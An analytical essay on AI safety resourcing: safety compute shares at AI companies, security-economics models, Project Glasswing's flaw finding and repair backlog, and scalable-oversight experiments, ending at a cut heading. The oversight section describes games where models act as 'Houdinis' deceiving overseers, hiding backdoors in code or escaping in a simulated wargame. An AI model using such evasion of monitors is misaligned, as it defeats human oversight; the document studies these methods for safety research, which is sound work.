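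The result depends even more on how a company classifies jobs that serve both purposes, such as training on human feedback. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also lean toward a broad definition of capability work. They think the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect rule, and they would rather label a harmless job "capabilities" than let a company under a compute limit pass off capability research as something else. If mixed jobs use a tenth of research compute, a company that reports a safety share of 6 percent under Dean and Larsen's rule could report 16 percent by counting all those jobs as safety.

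OpenAI's 1 to 2 percent was one team's share of the company's compute, while Anthropic's 6 percent is the share of its research compute used for all its safety work. The figures therefore don't show that Anthropic devotes three to six times as large a share of its compute to safety as OpenAI did.

Figures from a single week can also mislead. If safety projects normally use 6 units of compute a week and other research uses 94, safety's share is 6 percent. In the last stage of a large training run, other research might need 194 units, and safety's share would fall to 3 percent even though safety projects still used 6 units. When testers are examining a finished model before its release, safety might use 12 units, and its share would rise to about 11 percent. A single week also can't show a trend. Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks, and Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation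 Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants outside auditors to verify such reports.

For other companies, even total compute is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide because Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other AI products. If DeepMind had used 6 percent of its compute for safety, that would have been between 60,000 and 150,000 H100 equivalents. Meta's figures have a similar problem. The estimates of total compute don't show how much either company uses for safety.

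On the cover of its share-sale filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic states that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI and the interests of the people it affects. This status legally allows directors to spend money on safety but sets no minimum. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the company is playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. As he reads the filing, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If he is right, capability researchers will have a strong claim to new chips.

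### A constant share of a growing total

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Epoch AI, November 2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year.

If Anthropic's research compute grows fourfold a year, as its total spending does, and safety keeps 6 percent of it, then in two years safety work will use 96 percent as much compute as all of Anthropic's research does now. Even if safety's share halved every year, the compute it uses would still double.

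Anthropic's third-quarter spending amounts to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. If two thirds of that is for research and 6 percent of the research is safety work, safety compute costs about $1.6 billion a year, close to what philanthropic funders may commit to the entire field in 2026. This figure is rough because it applies one July week and an estimated split to a whole year. For 2025, Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training its models, and 6 percent of that would be about $0.25 billion. The estimate of roughly $1 billion for all safety spending in 2025 excluded the companies' compute, so including Anthropic's safety compute alone might raise it by a quarter.

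Computing power for capability research grows just as fast. If safety research has 6 units of computing power and other research has 94, and both quadruple each year, they will have 96 and 1,504 after two years. If returns to research are equal on both sides, the ratio of their outputs stays the same. Whether that ratio is enough depends on how fast the need for safety work grows.

The growth also depends on sales. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that compute costs reached 58 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. The supply of chips limits growth too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their compute keeps quadrupling each year while the world's triples, they will use about 80 percent of it within five years. After that,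 their compute can grow little faster than the world's supply of chips, and a safety team that wants much more will have to take it from other uses.

### Whether compute limits safety research

Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and compute is useless without ideas to test. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, expresses this with a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

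$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \, C^{0.45}$$

Here $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is research compute. Doubling compute alone raises output by 37 percent, while doubling both compute and labour doubles output.

The formula describes AI research in general, but it seems to apply reasonably well to safety research that involves training and testing models. It implies that a team that gets a tenth of the compute it planned for produces about 35 percent as much research as it would have with the full amount. That would have been a serious loss for Superalignment, which had a deadline and some of the field's best-known researchers.

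Compute becomes more important as AI systems do more of the research. If they quadruple a team's research labour but the team gets no more chips for experiments, its output only roughly doubles. The AI systems also need chips to run on. A company could therefore give its safety team thousands of AI systems to work as researchers, yet lack the chips to test most of their ideas promptly.

However, compute can't replace people or time. By Gan's formula, even a twentyfold increase in safety's share of compute would not triple the speed of safety research. Theoretical work needs few chips, and groups outside the companies are short of experienced researchers.

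Anthropic's safety staff don't seem short of compute either. Olson's count leaves about 170 safety staff for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Even if all of them worked at Anthropic, $1.6 billion a year would come to more than $9 million of compute each. FAR.AI's new grant comes to $320,000 a year per researcher for everything, including salaries. Experiments on the largest models are expensive, so $9 million may pay for fewer of them than it seems. Still, another $1 million of chips would probably help an outside group more than it would help Anthropic.

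Compute is most clearly the limit when a team has experiments ready to run but no chips to run them on. According to its members, OpenAI's Superalignment team was in that position. Anthropic's 6 percent safety share doesn't show whether its researchers are too, because the company could have granted all the compute they asked for or refused most of it. It would help if companies also published how much compute their safety teams had requested.

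## Security economics and the software flaws of 2026

For more than twenty years, economists who study computer security have studied how much a company should spend to protect something valuable, and when a small budget is enough. AI companies face a similar question. Some of the economists' models include opponents who adapt to the defence, and others include defenders who depend on one another. In 2026 AI systems found tens of thousands of software flaws, so there are now records to check the economists' work against.

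### How much protection is worth paying for

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm that wants to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Let $v$ be the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra on protection. Let $L$ be the loss from a successful attack, scaled down by the chance that anyone attacks at all, and let $S(z,v)$ be the chance that an attack succeeds once the firm has spent $z$. The firm's expected gain from the spending is

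$$[v - S(z,v)]\,L - z$$

It should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar:

$$-\frac{\partial S}{\partial z}\,L = 1$$

The answer depends on how fast money reduces the risk. One of the two formulas that Gordon and Loeb try is

$$S(z,v) = \frac{v}{(\alpha z + 1)^{\beta}}$$

where $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta \geq 1$ measure how productive the spending is. Each dollar helps less than the one before it. Putting this formula into the condition and solving for $z$ gives the best amount to spend:

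$$z^* = \frac{(v\beta\alpha L)^{1/(\beta+1)} - 1}{\alpha}$$

Suppose a firm stands to lose $1 million, and an attack is certain to come and has a 60 percent chance of succeeding. Spending $100,000 would halve that chance, and $200,000 would cut it to a third:

$$S(z) = \frac{0.6}{1 + z/100{,}000}$$

The best amount to spend is then about $145,000, which lowers the chance of a breach to 24 percent and the expected loss from $600,000 to $245,000. A further $100,000 would reduce the expected loss by only $71,000, so the firm should not spend it.

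The best amount is always well below the expected loss. Dividing it by $vL$, the expected loss without extra protection, and writing $x$ for $\alpha v L$ gives

$$\frac{z^*}{vL} = \frac{(\beta x)^{1/(\beta+1)} - 1}{x} \;\leq\; \left(\frac{\beta}{\beta+1}\right)^{\beta+1} < \frac{1}{e}$$

The expression after the first inequality sign is the highest value the fraction can reach for any $x$. It is 25 percent when $\beta = 1$ and about 30 percent when $\beta = 2$, and it approaches $1/e$, or about 37 percent, as $\beta$ grows. The firm in the example spends 24 percent of its expected loss.

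Gordon and Loeb's other formula, $S = v^{\alpha z+1}$, gives the same ceiling. The fraction becomes $\ln x / x$, with $x = -\alpha v L \ln v$, which peaks at $1/e$ when $x = e$. Under this formula, badly exposed information can be so expensive to protect that the firm does best to spend nothing on it.

Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, describe later work on the ceiling. The ceiling holds whenever each extra dollar removes no larger a fraction of the remaining risk than the last. It can fail if early spending achieves little and later spending achieves a lot. Some research is probably like that, since a half-finished method for telling whether a model is lying may be worth nothing.

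These formulas don't include what the firm spends on its products. The firm in the example could spend $1 billion on product development, about 7,000 times what it spends on protection, and still be spending the right amount on protection. So the ratio of roughly 100 to 1 between capability and safety spending can't show on its own that safety gets too little. We would also need to know how much there is to lose and how much risk each dollar of safety spending removes.

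Better methods can matter more than the budget. If they let each dollar spent on protection do what four dollars did before, the firm in the example should cut its spending to $97,000, and its chance of a breach would still fall to 12 percent. Reaching 12 percent with the old methods would cost $390,000.

None of this shows how much to spend on AI safety. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national or public assets, because someone who faces ruin will pay more to avoid it than the average loss would justify. They also assume that the firm decides once and that attackers don't react to its decision.

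### Losses that fall on other people

Suppose a breach at the same firm costs society $100 million in total, of which the firm bears only $1 million. The firm has no financial reason to spend more than $145,000 on security, but the best amount for society is about $2.35 million. That is only 16 times as much for a loss 100 times as large, because returns diminish. If the firm spends only $145,000, society's expected loss is $24.5 million. Spending another $2.2 million would reduce this to $2.4 million, saving about $10 for each extra dollar spent.

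In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson gives an example from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

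Anderson also repeats the economist Hal Varian's point that computer users may pay $100 for software that protects their own machines, but are unlikely to pay even $1 to stop attackers from using those machines against Amazon or Microsoft. An AI company that bears only part of the harm from an accident likewise has a weak incentive to prevent it, and competition may weaken that incentive further. A company's safety budget is therefore poor evidence of how much safety work is worth doing.

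### When one good effort is enough

The discussion so far has assumed one defender. When there are several, economists distinguish three ways their efforts can combine. Under total effort, protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, as when many people search the same program for flaws. Under best shot, it depends only on the most successful effort, as when one laboratory develops a vaccine that everybody can use. Under weakest link, it depends on the least careful participant, as when one low stretch of a sea wall lets in the flood.

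Suppose nine teams each put in 10 units of effort and a tenth puts in 1. If one of the nine doubles its effort, total effort rises from 91 to 101 and the best shot rises from 10 to 20, but the weakest link stays at 1. If the tenth team catches up instead, total effort rises to 100 and the weakest link rises from 1 to 10, but the best shot stays at 10. Almost the same amount of extra work can be very valuable or worthless, depending on which team does it.

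A published alignment method resembles best-shot protection. If one group finds a method that works reliably, every developer can use it, even if the other groups failed. This is the most hopeful case for a small field, because a few hundred good researchers could be enough however many people work on capabilities. But each developer would like someone else to pay for the work, and a method that works over only a limited range of capability will have to be replaced.

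Safe deployment everywhere resembles weakest-link protection. Suppose ten developers have models that could help someone build a biological weapon, and nine of them block such requests well. A person who wants help will go to the tenth, and further spending by the other nine won't reduce that danger. A developer whose model lacks the dangerous ability becomes a link only when its model catches up. With weakest-link protection, each developer at least has some reason to match the others, since its own neglect would undo everyone's work, but that reason is weak if the developer bears little of the damage.

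Searching models for faults is closer to a task that depends on everyone's total effort, at least while different testers find different faults. The same 100 to 1 imbalance could therefore leave safety research with enough people to invent a method but too few to get every developer to apply it properly.

### Opponents who adapt

A defence that works against today's attack may only send the attacker elsewhere. Böhme and Moore (2010) give the example of British banks replacing signatures with chips and PINs for card payments. Fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. But criminals switched to cash machines abroad and purchases made without the card, where the new protection did not apply, and they did so much faster than the banks had foreseen.

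Their model, the iterated weakest link, turns this into a game with many rounds. A defender has an asset worth $1 million and faces 25 possible attacks, each of which would cost the defender $25,000. The cheapest attack is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on. In every round the defender chooses which attacks to block, and the attacker uses the cheapest one left if it is profitable. The attacker knows the true cost of each attack, while the defender has only an estimate.

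| Defender's uncertainty about attack costs | Attacks blocked, with one chance to invest | Rounds with a successful attack | Attacks blocked at the start, with later chances to invest | Rounds with a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With no uncertainty, the defender blocks the eleven attacks that cost no more than the $25,000 at stake. With a great deal of uncertainty and only one chance to invest, it gives up, because it can't tell which defences are worth buying. If it can invest again later, it blocks a few attacks, waits to see what the attacker does and then fixes the weakness. So a company that suffers some breaches may have been spending sensibly, at least from its own point of view. (Böhme and Moore leave out the cost to everyone else.)

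AI developers work partly in this way when they release a model, watch how it misbehaves and correct it. This saves a small safety team a lot of work, because it doesn't have to guess every fault in advance. But in the economic model, each successful attack destroys only 2.5 percent of the asset. A single irreversible failure might leave no later round in which to use the lesson.

Ebel and Mitra study an attacker who can try again and again. Each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $s$, and a success is worth $G$. The attacker sees how good the defence is and chooses the number of attempts $y$ that maximizes

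$$G\,[1-(1-s)^y] - c\,y$$

Even the first attempt is not worth making if

$$s \leq 1 - e^{-c/G}$$

Ebel and Mitra use the term "price of deterrence" for the cost of lowering $s$ to that level. In one of their examples, the defender could lose $100,000, the attacker could gain $70,000, and each attempt costs the attacker $3,500. The attacker gives up once the chance of success per attempt is below 4.9 percent.

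Suppose that chance starts at 60 percent. With the formula for protection that Ebel and Mitra use in this example, the defender's choices work out as follows:

| Defender's choice | Spending | Chance that the attacker eventually gets in | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | 95% | $94,500 |
| Spend what Gordon and Loeb's formula recommends | $14,600 | 80% | $94,800 |
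| Pay the price of deterrence | $87,900 | 0% | $87,900 |

The modest budget is slightly worse than spending nothing. It cuts each attempt's chance of success from 60 to 22 percent, but the attacker responds by making about six attempts instead of three. The defender does best by spending 88 percent of the possible loss, far above the 37 percent ceiling. In other cases, Ebel and Mitra find that the defender should spend nothing or an intermediate amount. When the opponent adapts, a large increase in effort may solve a problem that a small increase doesn't reduce at all.

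### Capability researchers are not attackers

The imbalance in AI research is unlike a contest between 100 units of attack and one of defence, because capability researchers don't look for gaps in safety work to exploit. A company that hires another hundred of them hasn't added a hundred attempts to defeat its safeguards. Much of what they build helps safety researchers too, and a catastrophe would harm them like everyone else. Better safety methods also wouldn't make them stop, as strong defences can with attackers. Such methods may even encourage a company to go faster, because it can then sell more capable models.

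The opponents in AI safety are people who try to misuse models and, possibly, models with unwanted aims, which raise the separate problem of a weaker overseer facing a stronger model. Capability research makes these opponents stronger. If AI cut the cost of an attempt in Ebel and Mitra's example from $3,500 to $350, the attacker would keep trying until the chance of success per attempt fell below 0.5 percent. Deterrence, which was affordable before, would then cost about $770,000 to protect against a loss of $100,000, so a defender with the same budget would do best to spend nothing.

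Software flaws also differ from faults in AI models in that a programmer can usually find and replace the code responsible. When developers find that a model lies under certain conditions, they often can't say which part of the model is responsible, and retraining it may change other behaviour as well. Experience with software therefore probably makes repair look easier than it will be for AI.

### How a large defence misses one flaw

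In Anderson's paper, the defender has far more resources than the attacker and still loses. A member of the Irish Republican Army wants to break into a British Army computer, and an army security officer wants to stop him. The software has a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. The attacker can test for 1,000 hours a year. The officer has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

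After a year the attacker has found about one flaw. The officer has found about 10,000, or 1 percent of the total, so there is about a 1 percent chance that he has found the attacker's flaw. (Anderson prints 100,000 flaws and 10 percent, ten times what his assumptions give. The correct figures strengthen his point.) To have an even chance of finding the attacker's flaw, the officer would need about 690 million hours of testing, 69 times what he has.

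Anderson considers three ways out:

- Perhaps only 1 percent of the flaws matter for security. The attacker then needs a hundred helpers, or a black market in flaws, which still takes far less effort than an adequate defence.
- One change may remove many flaws together. A new compiler, the program that turns source code into a form that a computer can run, might eliminate half of the dangerous ones.
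- Designers can make the security-critical part of a system so small that testers can find all its flaws. Anderson doubted that software companies would do this, because it would make life harder for the developers they wanted to attract.

The calculation also assumes that different testers find different flaws, and AI may be changing that. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AI makes it more likely that several people will discover the same flaw. Suppose AI makes 10,000 of the million flaws a thousand times easier to find, for both sides. In a year the attacker finds about ten of these and one of the others. The officer finds practically all of the easy ones, including the attacker's ten, but probably still misses the harder flaw that the attacker found.

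This helps defenders only if they fix the ten before attackers use them. It also raises the risk of keeping a flaw secret while waiting for a repair. If outsiders have a 1 percent chance per day of finding a particular flaw, they have a 26 percent chance of finding it within 30 days and a 60 percent chance within 90. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's wait before publishing a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to the rating agency Moody's. Many repairs will miss the new deadline unless patching becomes much faster.

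### Finding and fixing flaws in 2026

The public catalogue of software flaws gained 93,450 entries between January and November 9, 2026, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, the French technology site Clubic put the total above 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the number for all of 2025. Attackers exploited about 1.4 percent of them, roughly the same share as before, so the number of exploited flaws also about doubled, to around 1,400 in 2026.

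Because attackers use such a small share of flaws, a defender can survive without fixing all of them. In principle, a defender could wait to see which flaws attackers use and repair 1,400 instead of 100,000, much as in Böhme and Moore's game. But the first victims are harmed before anyone else learns which flaws to repair, and the 1,400 figure leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed.

The best public record of how flaws move from discovery to repair comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. The project gives companies and open-source projects access to Anthropic's strongest models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports some of the flaws it finds to open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers, and lists these flaws in a public ledger.

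Finding software flaws has become much easier. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found less than 20 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and more than 85 percent in 2026. Capability research has greatly helped defenders in this way, although attackers can use the same models.

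KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared VulnCheck's numbers with Anthropic's own dashboard. On November 2 the dashboard and the ledger showed the following:

| Stage | Flaws | Share of all findings |
|---|---|---|
| Found by AI | 37,966 | 100% |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% |
| Patched by maintainers, according to the dashboard | 629 | 1.7% |
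| Marked fixed in the ledger | 217 | 0.6% |

The security firms judged 94.2 percent of the flaws they checked to be real. The reported flaws include more than those that passed this check, because Anthropic also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything.

The two counts of repairs have led to different judgments of the project. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis by VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity, who uses the lower count. After removing duplicates and withdrawn entries, Garrity counted 5,276 flaws in the ledger. Of these, 217 were marked fixed, 4,866 had been reported but not marked fixed, and 193 had not yet been reported by Anthropic. KIberblick prefers the dashboard's count of 629, which includes flaws that maintainers patched without replying to Anthropic. That count seems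 the better measure of whether software became safer, but it is still only 12 percent of the reported flaws.

KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and ends its article by advertising its own products. The ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits any flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found and patched in their own programs.

Some of the gap between reports and repairs is delay, since a maintainer who received a report in October had little time to act on it by November 2. But the ledger already contained 2,736 flaws on September 8, and even if all 217 flaws marked fixed eight weeks later were among them, that would be only 8 percent. During those eight weeks, total findings rose by 11,813, or 45 percent, while the number marked fixed rose by 15. If finding flaws had been the limit on the defence, that increase should have produced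 many more repairs.

### Which human step was the bottleneck

By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, but people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them. Anthropic says it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The security experts in Todd (2026), *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, say the real bottleneck is repairing the flaws.

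Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine were still awaiting assessment. Earlier in the year he had spent hours on five supposedly confirmed flaws; only one was real, and it was of low severity. When Anthropic sends unchecked reports, maintainers have to check them, which leaves less time for repairs.

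The reports also overstate how severe the flaws are. KIberblick cites an evaluation in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. When nearly every flaw is rated urgent, maintainers can't tell from the ratings which to repair first.

Anderson predicted something like this in 2001, joking that the army officer's bug reports would become such a "firehose" that Microsoft would set its email to delete them unread. In October 2026 curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because so many reports were arriving from all sources, and asked people to post them publicly instead.

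Duplicates add to the work because people have to spend time working out that two reports describe the same flaw. The ledger listed two duplicates on September 8 and 1,670 on November 2. VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding sits unrepaired, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. If so, some duplicates are good news, because the flaw is already fixed.

Organizations that control their own software seem to do much better at fixing flaws. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October 2026 than in any earlier full year. Internal "issues" may be much smaller problems than the flaws in the ledger, so the numbers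 aren't directly comparable. Still, both companies can pay staff to make repairs and have them start immediately, and Anthropic can't do either for the 680 open-source projects that received its reports.

A small project can also do well if it checks its findings before reporting them. KIberblick's AI-assisted search has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, each with evidence that a maintainer can follow, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them, or 96. These figures are KIberblick's own, and it may have picked easier flaws or more active projects. Still, 96 is almost half the number marked fixed in Anthropic's ledger, from a tiny fraction as many findings.

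In 2026, flaws in open-source software were being found faster than people could check and fix them. It seems that Anthropic was short of time for checking and maintainers were short of time for repairs. Using more computing power to search for flaws would have added to the backlog. Paying experienced programmers to check reports and write patches would probably have helped more, though maintainers would still have had to review the patches.

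Safety research on AI models could have the same problem. If AI systems get much better at finding unwanted behaviour in other models, developers may learn about thousands of faults and have time to understand only a few. Counting discovered faults would then make safety research look more successful than it was.

### Proofs that rule out a kind of flaw

A mathematical proof can show that software is free of a whole class of flaws, whereas testing can find many flaws and still miss one. Until recently, such proofs took so much expert work that few projects tried them. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

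In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, the announcement, describes joint work with a partner, Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it found. For one library, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

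This is close to the remedies that Anderson thought most promising. It also reduces the work that held up Project Glasswing, because when a computer checks the proof, nobody has to review thousands of reports to see which are real. People still have to confirm that the proved property is the one they care about, and maintainers still have to accept any patches.

The proofs also cover much less than readers may assume from the word "verified". The proof in the example above doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that run several tasks at once, or mistakes that leak data without a memory error. The comparison with seL4 makes the new work look stronger than it is, because the seL4 proof shows that the code does everything its specification requires.

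AI developers could use such proofs to protect the software around a model, including the restricted environment in which it runs. That would let a small safety team secure part of the system without finding every flaw in it. Alignment is much harder to prove, because nobody has yet found a way to write "this model pursues what its developers intend" as precisely as "this program never reads outside its own memory", which a computer can check.

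## Experiments with weaker models overseeing stronger ones

Most of what AI models produce comes without a proof that a computer could check, so a person or another model has to judge it. That gets harder as models become more capable than their judges. Scalable oversight means using limited effort from people or trusted models to supervise systems that may be better at the task than their supervisors. For example, someone who can't read code might have one model write a program and a second model look for mistakes in it, then decide which of the two to believe.

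If weaker models can oversee stronger ones, a small safety effort could accomplish a lot. People could check each new model with help from models they already trust, without having to match its abilities themselves.

### OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment

OpenAI's Superalignment team published a well-known early test five months after it was formed. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small model stand in for human supervisors and a large one for a future AI system. They proceeded in three steps:

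1. They trained the small model on a task with correct answers, then had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained the large model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

Their measure, performance gap recovered, compares the three results:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{large model with weak labels} - \text{small model}}{\text{large model with correct answers} - \text{small model}}$$

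Suppose the small model gets 60 percent of the answers right and the large model gets 90 percent when trained on correct answers. If the large model gets 75 percent when trained on the small model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap. If it had copied all the small model's mistakes, it would have recovered none.

A student can beat its teacher here because the large model already learned a great deal in pretraining. The labels only have to show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to ten million times, and the large models nearly always did better than their supervisors. How much better depended on the task:

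| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the gap was small |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

The poor result on the last task is the most worrying for alignment, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

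Two changes to the training helped on some tasks. One encouraged the large model to keep its own confident answers when they disagreed with the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. The other trained models in stages, with each model labelling examples for a slightly larger one. This helped in chess, where large gaps in size between supervisor and student had been the problem, but made little difference on language tasks and none on preferences.

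When the gap in capability was large, the student often improved at first, then got worse with more training on the same labels as it learned to imitate its supervisor's errors. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also attributes the main limits to the quality of the weak model and to overtraining on its labels.

Burns and colleagues point out that their large models were trained on text by people who could already do these tasks. Knowledge that no human has may be harder to bring out. Also, none of the models in the experiment was trying to mislead its supervisor.

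### Four oversight games

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. They measured how each side's skill grew with the models' general capability.

They scored skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard has rating $E_G$ and the Houdini $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

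$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equally rated players each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points below their opponent wins about 9 percent of the time.

Engels and colleagues played the models against one another and gave each model two ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. For general capability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then fitted a line with up to three parts to each side's skill:

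$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \leq g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \geq g_2 \end{cases}$$

Here $g$ is general capability. Below $g_1$ a model is too weak to play the game, and above $g_2$ it plays as well as anyone can. In between, each extra point of $g$ adds $\alpha$ points of skill.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" used a counting game to test its proposed curve for how skill at a task changes with general capability. Players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Skill was flat among the weakest models, rose with capability, and levelled off once models had found the winning strategy. The flat parts didn't always appear in the oversight games, so the paper used a simpler line where it fit the results better.

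| Game | The Guard's task | How skill grew with general capability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find the player who is secretly eliminating them | Both sides improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | Guards improved, Houdinis did not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a malfunction hidden in a program | Both sides improved, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
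| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Guards improved, Houdinis hardly did | 9.4% |

Debate has a far higher success rate than the other three games, partly because a judge who guesses at random wins half of all debates, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. At a 400-point gap, oversight by debate did barely better than guessing.

The slopes are more encouraging for debate, where more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, the trend favored the model being overseen, because stronger models were better at producing altered programs that worked. They were no better at hiding the malfunctions, since Guards caught those working programs about equally often whichever model had written them. Guards also improved faster than Houdinis in Wargames, but their success rate is lowest there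 because weak Guards start so far behind.

These rates are rough guides at best. The 14 models scored between 1103 and 1377 on Chatbot Arena, a range of only 274 points, so a 400-point gap lies outside the data. The models were also early ones, the best being a version of GPT-4o, and they deceived the Guard because the researchers told them to. A model with its own reasons to deceive might do it differently, especially if it suspects it is being tested.

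### Nested oversight

The success rates in the table already account for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one, and so on up to the target model. Each step is easier than overseeing the target model directly, but every step has to succeed.

A simplified example shows when this helps. Let $D$ be the total gap in general capability and $B$ the overseer's built-in advantage, which is how many points better the overseer does when both sides are equally capable. With $n$ equal steps, the chance that all of them succeed is

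$$p(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(D/n - B)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

If the total gap is 400 points and each overseer has a built-in advantage of 400, the two cancel out in a single step, and oversight succeeds 50 percent of the time. With two steps, each overseer is only 200 points less capable than its target and succeeds 76 percent of the time, so both succeed 58 percent of the time. With four steps, each succeeds 85 percent of the time, but all four succeed only 52 percent of the time.

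The built-in advantage makes a much larger difference than the number of steps:

| Built-in advantage for the overseer | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

If checking work is no easier than doing it, extra steps only add chances to fail. A safety team would then do better to look for oversight that favours the overseer, for example by making the stronger model show its work in pieces that a weaker one can check.

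The size of the gap also matters a great deal. With a built-in advantage of 400 points, an 800-point gap reduces the best possible result from 58 to 33 percent, even with four steps. A 200-point gap raises it to 76 percent with a single step. A developer can narrow the gap by using a stronger overseer that it has good reason to trust, or by making each new model a smaller advance on the last.

This example simplifies the formula that Engels and colleagues use, which lets the overseer's skill and the Houdini's skill grow at different rates. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini's skill grows faster, so the overseer's advantage shrinks with each generation and eventually disappears. Two steps are best in that game over a middle range of gaps, and one step is best for larger gaps. Both versions assume that the steps are independent, but an early overseer that misses a fault may pass the same blind spot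 on to the next.

Even a good success rate wears down with repetition. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring this by a half-life: how long until the chance of having avoided every failure drops to half. At 94 percent per generation, the half-life is about 11 generations. If a new generation arrives every six months, that is about five and a half years, and if capability research doubles its speed, it is less than three. At 58 percent, the half-life is little more than one generation. (This matters most if a single failure is irreversible, which losing one of these games need not be.)

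### What more spending on the same overseer buys

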